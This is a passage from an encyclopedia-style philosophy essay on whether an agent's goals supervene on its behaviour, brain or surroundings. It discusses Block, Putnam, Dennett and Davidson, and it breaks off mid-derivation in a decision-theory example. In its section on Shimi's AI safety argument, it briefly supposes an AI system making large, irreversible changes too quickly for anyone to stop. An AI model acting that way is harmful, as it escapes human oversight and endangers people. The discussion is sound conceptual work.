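# Whether an agent's goals are fixed by its behaviour, its brain or its surroundings

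## What it means for goals to depend on behaviour, brain states or surroundings

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent is directed at bringing about, such as a full stomach, a warm room or a finished bridge. The agent need not have an explicit picture of it. Philosophers of mind disagree about what makes it true that an agent has one goal rather than another. Some think it is the agent's behaviour. Others think it is the agent's internal states, meaning its physical or computational condition, which in an animal is largely the state of its nervous system. Still others think that internal states are not enough and that the agent's surroundings also matter, including its past and its community.

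A standard way to compare these answers is to imagine duplicates. Could two agents behave alike in every possible situation and still want different things? Could two agents have identical brains and want different things because they live in different places? Both are questions about whether goals *supervene* on some set of facts.

### Supervenience

A set of properties A supervenes on a set of properties B if and only if no two things can differ in their A-properties without differing in their B-properties (*Supervenience*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005). Philosophers call the B-properties the base.

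The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates supervenience with the US dollar bill. The shapes on the bill supervene on the arrangement of the ink, since any paper with ink in the same places would show the same shapes. Being a dollar does not supervene on the ink, because a perfect counterfeit has the same marks but was printed by the wrong people. The base for being a dollar has to include facts beyond the paper, namely who printed it and where.

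Goals supervene on a base if no two possible agents can differ in their goals without differing in that base. This means that goals are a function of the base. Let $B(x)$ be everything about an agent $x$ that belongs to the base, and let $G(x)$ be its goals. Then some function $f$ gives $G(x) = f(B(x))$ for every possible agent. A counterexample is a pair of agents that are exactly alike in the base but differ in at least one goal, so that $B(x) = B(y)$ and $G(x) \neq G(y)$. Supervenience allows agents with different bases to share a goal, as when two people both want coffee but one walks to a café and the other boils a kettle. Similarly, a washing machine and a paper bag differ in almost every physical respect but are mentally alike, since neither has any mental properties.

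Because the definition says "cannot", a counterexample only has to be possible, and the kind of possibility required depends on the strength of the claim. The Wiedemann–Franz law ties a metal's electrical conductivity to its thermal conductivity, so no two metals can differ in only one of these under the actual laws of nature, though perhaps they could under other laws. Similarly, suppose two agents with the same behaviour but different goals could exist only under other laws. They would count against the claim that goals supervene on behaviour under any laws, but not against the weaker claim that goals do so under the actual ones.

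The philosopher Jaegwon Kim distinguished weak from strong supervenience. If goals weakly supervene on brain states, for example, then no two agents in the same possible world (a complete way things could have been) can have the same brain states but different goals. Strong supervenience also rules this out for agents in different possible worlds. The strong version is the relevant one for goals, because some of the best-known test cases compare an agent with how that same agent would have been in other surroundings.

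### Identity, reduction and finding out

Supervenience is a pattern of covariation. It does not explain why that pattern holds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* stresses. It is also weaker than several relations that people confuse with it.

Supervenience is weaker than identity. The volume of a perfect sphere fixes its surface area and the area fixes the volume, yet volume and area are different properties. Supervenience is also weaker than reduction, which explains what having a goal consists in wholly in terms of some other kind of fact. Reduction requires supervenience, because if having a goal just consists in behaving a certain way, two agents who behave alike must share their goals. Supervenience can hold without reduction, however. The fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on the colour of somebody's T-shirt, because arithmetic cannot vary at all and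 so cannot vary independently of the shirt, but the shirt's colour does not explain arithmetic. A single counterexample to supervenience therefore refutes a reduction to the same base, but proving supervenience does not establish the reduction.

Identifiability is a separate question, because it concerns what somebody could find out. The product of two prime numbers fixes which primes they are, because no other pair of primes has the same product, but if the product is many hundreds of digits long, there may be nobody who can work them out. Behaviour could fix goals in the same way, even if nobody knows how to compute the goals from it or will ever collect the data needed to do so. It may also be possible to identify goals reliably from behaviour that doesn't fix them. A doctor may reliably diagnose measles from a rash although some other disease could in principle produce an identical one,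 and an observer may be good at inferring goals from behaviour even if agents who would fool the observer are possible.

Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed when an evolved internal program controls it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that we cannot observe the program, so our judgements about goals must rest on something else. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, replies that Nagel confused what makes something goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. Okasha thinks Mayr's view has other problems, such as the genome not being much like a program, but that Nagel's objection does not count against it.

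Interpretivism is the view that to have beliefs and goals is to be well interpreted as having them, given one's behaviour. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds in the writings of Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson something like the conjecture that there is no gap between our best judgements of what a subject believes and desires and the truth about it. He illustrates this with an Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human being who can discover exactly what anybody believes and desires. If the conjecture is right, goals can be identified in principle, but actual observers may often fail to identify them because they have less evidence than the Ideal Interpreter and make mistakes with it.

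### What people mean by a goal

Whether goals supervene on behaviour depends a good deal on which of several things the word "goal" picks out.

A goal may be a represented aim, in which some state inside the agent stands for an outcome and steers the agent towards it. Okasha describes the simplest arrangement, in which a system compares its inner representation of the goal with its actual condition and then changes that condition. Piping plovers may have aims of this kind. They feign a broken wing when a predator comes near their young, and they adjust the display closely to the predator's position and movement. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau concluded from this that the bird wants to lead the predator away.

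A goal may also be something an observer ascribes to an agent because it makes sense of the agent's behaviour. Hunting *Portia* spiders take detours around obstacles, losing sight of their prey on the way. They appear to plan the route, but experiments suggest that they follow a simple rule, choosing their direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in their field of vision. It is still useful to describe a spider as trying to get round to its prey, even if nothing in the spider represents the route.

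Biologists also speak of a trait's function, meaning what it is for, and the function of a behaviour can differ from its goal. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. According to the philosopher Larry Wright, their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, and experimenters can confirm this by moving artificial lamps. The function of the movement is something that goes along with the light. Wright thought this was a steady supply of oxygen, but Okasha thinks avoiding predators is more likely. Artefacts also have functions, which they get from their designers.

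In reinforcement learning, a formal framework used in both psychology and computer science, a goal is a reward function. It assigns a number to each possible experience, and the agent aims to maximise some accumulation of those numbers over time. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the numbers matter only through the preferences they express. Doubling every reward changes the function but not the preferences. If each distinct reward function counted as a distinct goal, goals would fail to supervene on behaviour for the trivial reason that the same preferences can be written on different scales, as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

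The choice among these meanings can settle the question without any argument. On the standard theory, a biological function depends on what natural selection favoured in the past, so an exact copy of an organism without that ancestry would lack the function. By definition, then, internal states alone do not fix functions. If a goal is only whatever best explains an agent's behaviour, the behaviour fixes the goal almost by definition. The serious disagreement is about what agents are really directed at, where either answer needs an argument.

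### How much counts as behaviour

Suppose two rats press a lever for food, equally often and equally fast. The experimenter then conditions both rats to find the food unappealing. One rat stops pressing and the other carries on. By a criterion that Okasha takes from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, the rat that carries on was acting from habit, while stopping is a sign that the other rat had been pressing to get the food. Presumably the rats already differed in this way before the test, when they were pressing the lever equally often and equally fast.

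If goals depend on behaviour, the relevant behaviour is the agent's complete *policy*, meaning everything it would do in response to every possible sequence of inputs, including sequences that will never occur. Behaviour performed so far is a poor candidate, because two newborn animals that have not yet done anything have the same record, which gives us no reason to infer that they are disposed towards the same ends. Formally, a policy is a function from input histories to outputs, or to probabilities of outputs if the agent is partly random. Since these histories can be of any length, a policy also covers learning. What an agent would do after ten years of schooling is part of its policy now.

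Okasha doubts that widening the base to include hypothetical behaviour rescues a purely behavioural account of goals. He argues that a process's actual behaviour heavily underdetermines its goal. Hypothetical behaviour may help, but he would rather give up "the behaviorist pretence" and appeal directly to factors inside the system. His objection is about how to define goal-directedness and is not by itself a counterexample to supervenience. A counterexample would require two agents with the same complete policy but different goals.

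Behaviour can also be described in two ways. *Narrow behaviour* is the agent's output as it leaves the agent, such as muscle movements or electrical signals. *Wide behaviour* includes objects and effects in the world, such as filling a glass with water or cooling a room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* gives the example of two exact duplicates who turn on a tap with the same hand movement. One gets water, and the other, who lives on a planet where a different liquid runs from the taps, gets that liquid. The duplicates therefore differ in their wide behaviour even though their narrow behaviour is the same.

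A wide description of behaviour can include its effects but must leave out the agent's aim, which some ordinary descriptions mention. For the philosopher Colin McGinn, behaving greedily or loyally means acting on a certain aim through some bodily movement or other. *Narrow Content and Wide Psychology* goes further and treats behaviour as a process that includes the mental states that cause it. Either may be a good account of how people talk about conduct, but neither is useful as a base for goals, because each puts the goal into the base and so makes supervenience trivially true.

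### How the claims bear on one another

An agent's narrow policy supervenes on its internal states, because two internal duplicates given the same sequence of inputs under the same laws of nature will produce the same outputs, or the same probabilities of outputs. Supervenience is transitive, so if goals supervene on the narrow policy, they also supervene on internal states.

Two agents can produce the same outputs through quite different internal processes. For example, one might reason while the other looks up every response in an enormous table. Someone who thinks these agents could have different goals can consistently hold that internal states fix an agent's goals but behaviour does not.

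Internal duplicates therefore let us test two claims at once. If two of them could have different goals, then internal states do not fix goals, and neither does narrow behaviour, since internal duplicates must share a narrow policy. Their wide behaviour may still differ, as it did at the taps, so goals could still supervene on wide behaviour.

Wide behaviour depends on the agent's internal states and its surroundings together, so goals that supervene on wide behaviour also supervene on both together, but not necessarily on internal states alone. The table assumes that the agents are subject to the same laws of nature.

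| Goals supervene on... | A pair that would refute the claim | Other claims in the table that the same pair refutes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow policy | Two agents that would give the same outputs to every sequence of inputs, with different goals | None, unless they are also alike in a further base |
| Internal states | Two internal duplicates with different goals | Narrow policy |
| Wide behaviour, actual and potential | Two agents that would have the same effects on the same objects in every case, with different goals | None, unless they are also alike in a further base |
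| Internal states plus surroundings | Two internal duplicates with the same environment, history and community, and with different goals | All the others |

Internalists and externalists disagree about the second row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* defines the dispute for states such as intentions, beliefs and desires. Internalism is true of a mental state if being in that state, with that content, supervenes purely on the subject's intrinsic properties, which are those that do not depend on anything outside the subject. Otherwise, externalism is true of it. Externalists can accept that the brain matters a great deal, since they claim only that what goes on inside the body does not always determine by itself the content of a subject's mental states.

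The bottom row is the hardest to refute, partly because it claims so little. Kim imagined a world that differs from ours only by one extra molecule of ammonia in a ring of Saturn. If "surroundings" means the whole universe, that molecule counts as a difference in surroundings, so supervenience would allow the people in the two worlds to differ mentally to any degree. A useful version has to specify which surroundings matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* describes a way to find them, which is to vary one feature of the environment at a time and keep only the features with which the property in question could vary.

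### One agent over time

All of these claims compare two agents. A related claim, about one agent over time, is that its goals cannot change unless its behaviour (or its brain, or its surroundings) changes. Davidson, who brought the word "supervenience" into the philosophy of mind in 1970, gave both forms as alternatives when he described how the mental depends on the physical.

The two claims are not equivalent. If the two-agent claim covers the same agent on Monday and on Friday, it includes the claim about change. But the claim about change could be true while the two-agent claim is false. Suppose two dogs have the same complete policy, but one wants its owner's approval and the other wants the biscuits that come with approval. If neither dog could change its goal without starting to act differently, the claim about change would hold for both, even though they behave alike and want different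 things. This description contains no contradiction, but whether such a pair could exist is a further question.

Tyler Burge described what philosophers now call slow switching, in which a person moves to a place where a different liquid fills the lakes and, over a long stay, comes to have thoughts about the local liquid without noticing any change. Her surroundings seem to have changed what she thinks about, and perhaps what she wants. But the case does not show that such changes can happen without an internal change, because no living brain stays the same for that long. A cleaner comparison is between the traveller and an internal duplicate who never left home.

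## The argument that goals cannot differ unless behaviour differs

If goals supervene on the narrow policy, two agents that would respond in the same way to every possible sequence of inputs must have the same goals. One argument for this claim starts from what people use goal attributions for, and another from the role goals play in producing action.

### Shimi's argument from prediction

Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, argued from prediction in a post called *Goal-directedness is behavioral, not structural*. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system pursues goals at all. Shimi wanted to know whether advanced AI systems have to be goal-directed, and whether making them less so would make them safer.

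1. We attribute goal-directedness to a system in order to predict other properties, such as how safe it is and how competitive (how well it performs against rival systems).
2. Those properties depend only on the system's complete behaviour.
3. The prediction is one-to-one, so that systems with different degrees of goal-directedness differ in the predicted properties.
4. Therefore, systems with the same complete behaviour are equally goal-directed.

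Shimi uses "complete behaviour" to mean what the system would do in every environment, which amounts to its policy. He holds that two systems that always behave alike are equally goal-directed, even if one contains a huge lookup table and the other a homunculus, a little person working the controls.

Let $b(x)$ be the complete behaviour of a system $x$, $d(x)$ its degree of goal-directedness, and $s(x)$ its safety and competitiveness. By the second premise, if $b(x) = b(y)$ then $s(x) = s(y)$. On a strict reading of the first premise, goal-directedness alone is enough to predict the other properties, so $s(x) = h(d(x))$ for some function $h$. By the third premise, $h$ is injective, meaning it never gives the same output for two different inputs. So if $b(x) = b(y)$, then $h(d(x)) = h(d(y))$, and therefore $d(x) = d(y)$.

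The last step fails without the third premise. Suppose we measure goal-directedness from 0 to 10, and every system that scores 7 or more is equally unsafe and equally competitive. Then a system that scores 7 and one that scores 9 could behave alike without contradicting the first two premises. Shimi saw that he needed the third premise and stated it. He accepted it because safety and performance seem to vary a great deal with goal-directedness. But a child's height also varies a great deal with age, and two children of different ages can be the same height.

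Commenters on the post objected to the prediction in two ways. One compared goal-directedness with anger. Knowing whether people are angry helps us judge whether they are safe to be around, but two equally angry people may not be equally safe, because one of them is tired and goes to bed instead of starting a fight. So $s$ depends on more than $d$, and an angry but exhausted man might be exactly as safe as a calm one. Another commenter thought that an AI system could be dangerous without pursuing any goal, as nuclear weapons are, by making large and irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop. A goal-directed system and an undirected one could then be equally unsafe, and the prediction would not be one-to-one.

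The second commenter also thought that Shimi had the causal order wrong. Goal-directedness causes behaviour, and behaviour makes a system safe or unsafe. Influenza and fever show why the order matters. We can predict whether a patient has a fever from whether she has influenza, and fever depends only on temperature. It does not follow that whether she has influenza depends only on her temperature, since another illness could produce the same reading.

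The commenter who brought up anger doubted that anyone could define it by behaviour, because angry people often fantasise about punching someone, and people can pretend to be angry when they aren't. Shimi replied that if we only want to predict punches, we can ignore any difference between real and pretended anger that would not affect behaviour in any situation. This is true, but a person could still be either angry or pretending, even if the difference doesn't matter for prediction.

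The same commenter thought that a pair of generally intelligent systems with identical behaviour and different cognition was too remote from experience to shape our concepts. The commenter granted that an infinite lookup table could in theory produce such a pair, but argued that an engineer measuring rocket parts does not need a concept of length that works for parts moving at the speed of light. This may be good advice about everyday concepts, but it doesn't settle a question about supervenience, because a counterexample only has to be possible.

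Shimi agreed that his argument probably failed against the point about anger, and he accepted all but one of the other commenter's criticisms. The commenter had suggested that an account of goal-directedness should start from human beings, because building AI that does what humans want presupposes that humans want things. Shimi answered that his questions were about AI. He still wanted to treat two systems with the same behaviour as equally goal-directed, but he admitted that he had no conclusive argument against people who think we must look inside a system to say which features of its behaviour matter.

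In a later post, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi described many of his earlier ideas as confused and thanked Richard Ngo, among others, for comments that had made him think. He makes a more modest claim there. He argues that the range of behaviours that worry people about goal-directed AI is worth understanding even for someone who prefers a structural definition, because a structural definition would also have to constrain how the system behaves. He denies that he is a behaviourist, and he thinks that looking inside a system is probably the only practical way to find out what it will do. Someone who denies that goals supervene on behaviour could accept all of this.

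The original argument is about how goal-directed a system is, not what its goals are. Two thermostats of the same make, one set to 18 degrees and the other to 25, are equally goal-directed but have different goals. We could try to extend the argument by replacing degrees of goal-directedness with goals, and safety with everything the system would bring about. But the one-to-one premise would then be that agents with different goals would always differ in something that depends on their behaviour. That is nearly the conclusion, so it needs a separate argument.

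### The argument from causal role

Such an argument is available if goals are among the causes of action.

1. An agent with a goal tends to do what it believes will bring the goal about.
2. If two agents have the same beliefs but different goals, there is a possible situation in which both believe that some action would serve a goal that only one of them has, at no cost to anything else that either wants.
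3. In that situation they would act differently.
4. Therefore, their policies differ.

Suppose two campers with the same beliefs are gathering firewood, one because he wants to cook and the other because he wants to keep warm. If somebody brought them a hot meal, the first would stop and the second would go on. They differ in what they would do even if nobody ever brings the meal.

The argument works only if the campers have the same beliefs. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block recounts an objection to behaviourism by Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Someone who wants an ice cream cone is disposed to grasp the one in front of her only if she knows what it is, rather than taking it for a tube of axle grease. She must also have no stronger desire that taking it would frustrate, such as a desire not to owe anyone a favour. So no desire has a characteristic behaviour of its own. Two agents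 who differed in both beliefs and desires might still act alike, and the argument from causal role does not rule this out.

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar draws a stronger conclusion from a similar starting point. A brain's input-output properties, in his terms, are the ways its outgoing signals depend on its incoming ones. He argues that our desires and other cognitive features are whatever is primarily responsible for the behaviour and dispositions we normally take as evidence of them. Since input-output properties are primarily responsible for these, he concludes that cognitive features are input-output properties. He also argues that natural selection favoured brains mainly for the behaviour they produced, and favoured their wiring mostly as a means to that behaviour. He concedes that a critic could accept this evolutionary history and still hold that cognition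 partly consists in how the brain produces behaviour.

Input-output properties may not be responsible for behaviour, though Pelczar treats it as uncontroversial that they are. The fact that a brain would send a certain signal in response to a certain input is not obviously the cause of that signal. The brain's wiring is at least as good a candidate. Block mentions Gilbert Ryle's view that brittleness is merely the fact of breaking easily, not a cause of breaking, and the same might be true of a brain's input-output properties.

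In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) thought that the causal role of mental states counted against behaviourism. When scientists found the virus that causes polio, doctors concluded that some patients with all the symptoms but without the virus had never had the disease. Putnam concluded that causes are not logical constructions out of their effects. If goals are causes of behaviour, perhaps different goals could also have the same effects. A defender of supervenience can reply that the symptoms were only a small part of how the patients' bodies would have responded to every possible test. A complete policy is more like the results of all the tests, and it is much harder to imagine two patients, one with the virus and one without, who would give the same results on every test. Still, the idea of a cause does not rule out such a pair.

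The second step also fails for wishes that no action could serve. Suppose two men differ only in that one wishes his country had won a football match in 1950. He can't change the result, but the men's policies might still differ. He might say what he wishes if asked, and some sequence of inputs could convince both men that a machine can alter the past, after which only he would use it to change the result. We can remove these differences by supposing that the men cannot communicate and that nothing would ever persuade them that the past can change. The wish might then show up only in the man's mood and daydreams, and not in what he does. But such a wish doesn't direct him to bring anything about, so it isn't a goal. The argument therefore covers goals but not everything we would call a desire.

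### Goals that an agent fails to reach

The third step assumes that agents act on their goals when they get the chance. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) collects cases in which something stops them. A cat crouches at a mousehole, waiting to catch a mouse that never comes. Catching a mouse can be its goal even if it would not catch one that appeared. Its owner might hand it some salmon at that very moment, for example, and it would lose interest in the mouse. Tugby also uses an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler to show that an agent may be ready to pursue something that is not its goal. The cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it is not crouching there to get cream.

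These cases are a problem for defining each goal by a single conditional. They are a much weaker objection to supervenience, because the cat's policy also includes what it would do if the owner were out of the house, or if the smell of mice faded while the smell of cream did not. Tugby's own objection is to reducing goals to conditionals. He explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real property that makes the conditionals true and does not consist in them. Someone who accepts this can still hold that goals never differ without a difference in policy.

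A harder case is a bird of prey that systematically misses and wounds its prey instead of killing it. If unusual shadows are confusing the bird, it would kill in better light, so its policy differs from that of a bird that only wants to wound. Even if the fault lies in its nervous system and no circumstances would correct it, the bird might go back to finish off a wounded animal, or prefer prey that is easier to kill. If it would do nothing like this in any situation, a defender of supervenience has to deny that it is directed at killing. That denial is fairly easy to accept unless the bird compares the result of each attack with a stored representation of dead prey and registers a failure every time. In that case, anyone who thinks goals are represented aims will say that the bird is trying to kill and will never succeed.

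### Dennett and Davidson

Interpretivists have a reason to expect that goals cannot differ unless behaviour differs, and it does not require each goal to have its own effects. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, which means working out what beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation and expecting it to act on them. For Dennett, to have beliefs and goals is to behave in ways this strategy reliably predicts. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter trying to make sense of a stranger from what the stranger says and does in various circumstances. The interpreter looks for beliefs, desires and meanings that would make the stranger largely rational and largely right about the world. On views of this kind, if two agents would behave alike in the same circumstances, any interpretation that fits one fits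 the other equally well. This holds even when several interpretations fit equally well, so there is still no difference between the agents' goals.

The interpreter attributes beliefs and desires together, so the ice cream cone is no objection to interpretivism. Interpretivism also explains why we can attribute goals to creatures without knowing how they work. Block describes Martians who behave just like humans, contribute to our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds differ from ours as if their designers had made different engineering choices throughout. Block, though a critic of behaviourism, says it would be crude human chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. It would be just as strange to conclude that they never wanted to see the films.

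Interpretivism is hard to dismiss because it is difficult to say what fact about goals there could be beyond the facts about behaviour. Imagine a woman who seeks out her children whenever she can, gives up other things to be with them, and would do so in every possible situation. A sceptic suggests that she might really want something else. For the sceptic to be right, some fact would have to make it true that she does. We could not identify her goals by looking at her neurons alone, because we would find out what a pattern of activity in her brain was for largely by finding out what it contributed to her behaviour.

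Davidson's interpreter, however, needs to know what the stranger is responding to, so Davidson's view fits wide behaviour better than narrow behaviour. When jbkjr (2021) discussed Dennett's idea in connection with AI in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented that the idea does not explain why the intentional stance works on a given system. Without such an explanation, we have no reason to expect it to keep working in circumstances unlike any we have observed. jbkjr agreed that we need assumptions about the system's internal workings for that, but said that they supplement an account of agency based on the intentional stance and do not replace it. Shah accepted this. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more sceptical, concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour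 or from a model's internal states.

### Perfect actors

Movements often leave a person's goal unclear. Block observes that the same motions might be a throw or a dance to get ants off, depending on their mental cause. If the ants were removed, however, only the thrower would go on moving. Actors are a harder case because they adapt their performance to the circumstances. An atheist may talk and pray like a believer, on stage or to escape persecution. But as Pelczar points out, he is still disposed to deny that God exists once he is off stage or in more tolerant company, so he does not have the believer's policy.

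A perfect actor would keep up a pretence in every possible situation, and philosophers' usual example is someone pretending to be in pain. Block explains that the same behaviour could come from pain and ordinary preferences, or from no pain and an overwhelming desire to appear to be in pain. He thinks the example works for pain but not for intelligence, since any system that could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would seem to need intelligence to do it.

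Goals seem more like intelligence here. Suppose one servant wants his employer to prosper, while another only wants people to think him devoted. If both could do the employer a favour that nobody would ever discover, the pretender would have no reason to do it. He might do it anyway because he suspects that somebody is always watching, but then the servants differ in their beliefs as well as their goals, and the argument from causal role is not about such pairs. If he would do the favour even when he was certain that nobody would know, it is hard to maintain that he only cares about appearances. Similarly, a person who pretended in every possible situation to want to finish a bridge would have to finish it whenever he could.

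### Super-Spartans

Putnam's super-Spartans are people who can suppress all involuntary signs of pain. They do not wince, scream or sweat, and if they admit to being in agony, they do so in a pleasant voice. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone else, but for ideological reasons they think it important not to show it. A behaviourist might object that their children would still cry, so Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born fully acculturated, already knowing the adults' language, the multiplication table and the reasons for not showing pain. They may want to cry out, but they always suppress the desire.

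Putnam then imagines that we convert one adult super-Spartan to our way of thinking. The convert begins to wince and groan, but reports that his pains are no worse than before. Putnam thinks this is a problem for the behaviourist, who would have to say that one convert's behaviour makes it proper to attribute pain to the whole species, and that it would have been improper had he never lived. The objection is good against a view based on what people have actually done, but it does not work against one based on complete policies. If every super-Spartan would groan after a suitable conversion, that is true of each of them now, whether or not anyone ever converts. Their policies therefore differ from those of people who feel no pain.

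Putnam goes further with his "X-worlders", who do not even admit to having pains. In the passage that *Some objections to behaviorism* quotes, an X-worlder pretends not to know what pain is while thinking that he must not scream because it would disgrace his family. According to *brains and behavior* (2002), an essay on Putnam's argument, Putnam supposes that brains give off "V-waves", which scientists could decode, to meet the objection that there would be no way to tell that the X-worlder was in pain. The waves leave the X-worlder's body, so a determined behaviourist could count them as output. But then any internal difference that a good enough instrument could detect from outside would count as behaviour, and the two sides would have little left to disagree about.

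An X-worlder and somebody who truly feels no pain and says so are a counterexample only if no sequence of inputs would make them behave differently, even one that included a conversion, a drug or a promise of secrecy. Fear of disgrace alone would not guarantee that, but Block reads the case as one in which the pain behaviour is absent as a matter of law, and we can suppose that nothing would make the X-worlder show it. Many people will still think he could be in pain. It is less clear whether he wants the pain to stop. If he would take an anaesthetic when nobody could find out, his policy differs from the other person's after all. If he wouldn't take it under any circumstances, he may hate the pain, but he is not directed at ending it.

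The person in pain does seem to have a goal that the person without pain lacks, which is to hide his pain. Anyone who accepts that he is in pain and that nothing would reveal it can therefore claim a counterexample about goals too. This counterexample depends on pain being a feeling that could be present whatever the person would do. Pelczar, who discusses consciousness separately, says that we posit desires and beliefs to explain behaviour, unlike conscious states.

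### Machines with the same outputs and different structures

In computer science, machines with different structures routinely compute the same function. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moving between internal states, and then accepts or rejects the string. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. In a nondeterministic one, there may be several possible next states, and the automaton accepts a string if at least one route through them ends in acceptance. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts exactly the same strings, but the equivalent may need far more states. For example, some strings of 0s and 1s have a 1 as their twentieth symbol from the end. A nondeterministic automaton can accept exactly those strings with 21 states, while a deterministic one needs $2^{20}$, which is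 over a million.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* uses deterministic and nondeterministic automata to separate two ways of being goal-directed. A deterministic automaton can have the same mapping from inputs to outputs as a nondeterministic one, so the difference between them lies in their internal mechanism. Likewise, the post distinguishes systems whose behaviour we predict best by attributing goals to them from systems whose internal mechanism divides into a goal and a process that pursues it. Calling a person honest can also mean either that they tend to tell the truth or that they value it.

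The comparison shows that behaviour does not fix every property of a machine, but it does not show that goals are among the properties left open. Behaviour does fix some properties, such as which strings an automaton accepts. A tendency to tell the truth is much less than a policy, and we could expect to tell the two kinds of honest person apart by offering them a safe and profitable lie. Shimi made a similar point in a comment on the post's example of a maze-solver, which might use either good heuristics or a systematic search. He said the two would behave alike only in the mazes used for training and testing.

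Block's lookup-table machine is a much better candidate for a counterexample. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party's contributions are all sensible. The list is finite because people can type only finitely many strings in that time. To keep the machine's answers consistent, the programmers might choose the answers Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block says the machine has the intelligence of a toaster and all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers.

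Block extends the idea to a robot. If its sense organs can register only finitely many patterns, it can receive only finitely many sequences of them in a finite time, so programmers could in principle list a response to each. Suppose Aunt Bertha wants her nephew to visit, and the programmers use a perfect theory of her to write the list. The robot would telephone him, write to him if he did not answer, and cook his favourite meal if he agreed to come. Block draws a conclusion about intelligence, and he thinks older objections had already refuted behaviourist accounts of desire. But if his robot wants nothing, it is also a counterexample to the claim that goals cannot differ unless policies differ.

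One reply is that the robot would not behave like Aunt Bertha. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that Block's original machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Block considers the objection that a machine with old recordings could not discuss the latest news, and answers that it could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who hasn't heard any. The time limit does not help the behaviourist much either, because although no finite table can match a policy over input sequences of unlimited length, programmers could in principle make one that covers any human lifetime.

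The size of the table is a more serious difficulty. With only ten possible remarks at each turn, thirty turns would allow $10^{30}$ different sequences. Pelczar, who uses a version of the robot that runs on spreadsheets, says that building it would take more resources than the physical universe contains. If so, the robot may not count against a claim restricted to agents that could be built in our universe. It still counts against the broader claim that no possible agents could have the same policy and different goals.

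Pelczar accepts that the robot is possible and holds that it has the same beliefs and desires as the person it matches. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson say that it lacks a mind because its responses were all written down in advance, so its earlier states do not shape its later ones in the right way. Pelczar replies that they do, since which spreadsheet is open now depends on which ones were open before and what the robot has sensed in the meantime. Others object that the robot searches too inefficiently to be intelligent, a suggestion Block attributes to Dennett. Pelczar responds that warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to regulate their temperature, but still regulate it. He is right at least that inefficiency does not rule out pursuing a goal.

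Block himself thinks the machine merely echoes the intelligence of others. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters by copying each one's moves against the other. The man would be found out as soon as one of the grandmasters left the room, but no change of circumstances would expose the robot. Goals are also harder to credit to the programmers than puns are. The programmers may not care whether the nephew visits, and Aunt Bertha may be dead, so if anyone is trying to bring about the visit, it is the robot.

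The robot and Aunt Bertha have the same policy, but a policy covers only responses to inputs, and the two would respond differently to changes made inside them. If a surgeon could remove Aunt Bertha's wish to see her nephew, her responses would change in many situations at once, because the same wish guides all of them. If an engineer changed one entry in the robot's table, the other entries would stay the same. Someone who thinks that having a goal requires a single internal state that guides many actions can therefore say that Aunt Bertha wants the visit and the robot doesn't. A behaviourist has to say that the robot wants it too, even though each of its responses has a separate entry.

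## How far choices leave goals undetermined

The argument from causal role applies only to agents who have the same beliefs. If Chisholm and Geach are right that behaviour reflects beliefs and desires jointly, a difference in belief can hide a difference in desire, at least on a single occasion. A counterexample to the claim that goals supervene on the policy would need the difference in desire to stay hidden in every possible situation, and it is less obvious that this could happen.

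### Two people deciding whether to take an umbrella

Suppose A thinks the probability of rain is 1/2, while B thinks it is 3/4. They also value the possible outcomes differently. The table gives their utilities, which measure how much each of them values each outcome.

| | Umbrella in rain | Umbrella in sun | No umbrella in rain | No umbrella in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (probability of rain 1/2) | 6 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
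| B (probability of rain 3/4) | 4 | 8 | 0 | 16 |

In decision theory, a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A gives rain a probability of ½, so for her taking the umbrella has an expected utility of ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 5, and leaving it has ½ × 0 + ½ × 8 = 4. B gives rain a probability of ¾, so the figures are ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 8 = 5 and ¾ × 0 + ¼ × 16 = 4. Both take the umbrella, but once they have it with them, A would rather it rained, perhaps because she likes the sound, and B would rather have sun.

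Giving A and B the same evidence about the weather may not let us tell them apart. Suppose they hear a forecast of sun, which both think has a probability of 1/4 on days when it rains and 3/4 on days when it doesn't. A's probability of rain falls to 1/4, so taking the umbrella is now worth 4.5 to her and going without it is worth 6. B's probability falls to 1/2, and her figures are 6 and 8. Both leave the umbrella at home.

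This is no coincidence. B's utilities in the rain are A's multiplied by 2/3, and B's utilities in the sun are A's multiplied by 2. These factors are the ratios of A's probabilities to B's, so for every act $a$ and every state of the weather $s$,

$$p_B(s)\,u_B(a,s) = p_A(s)\,u_A(a,s).$$

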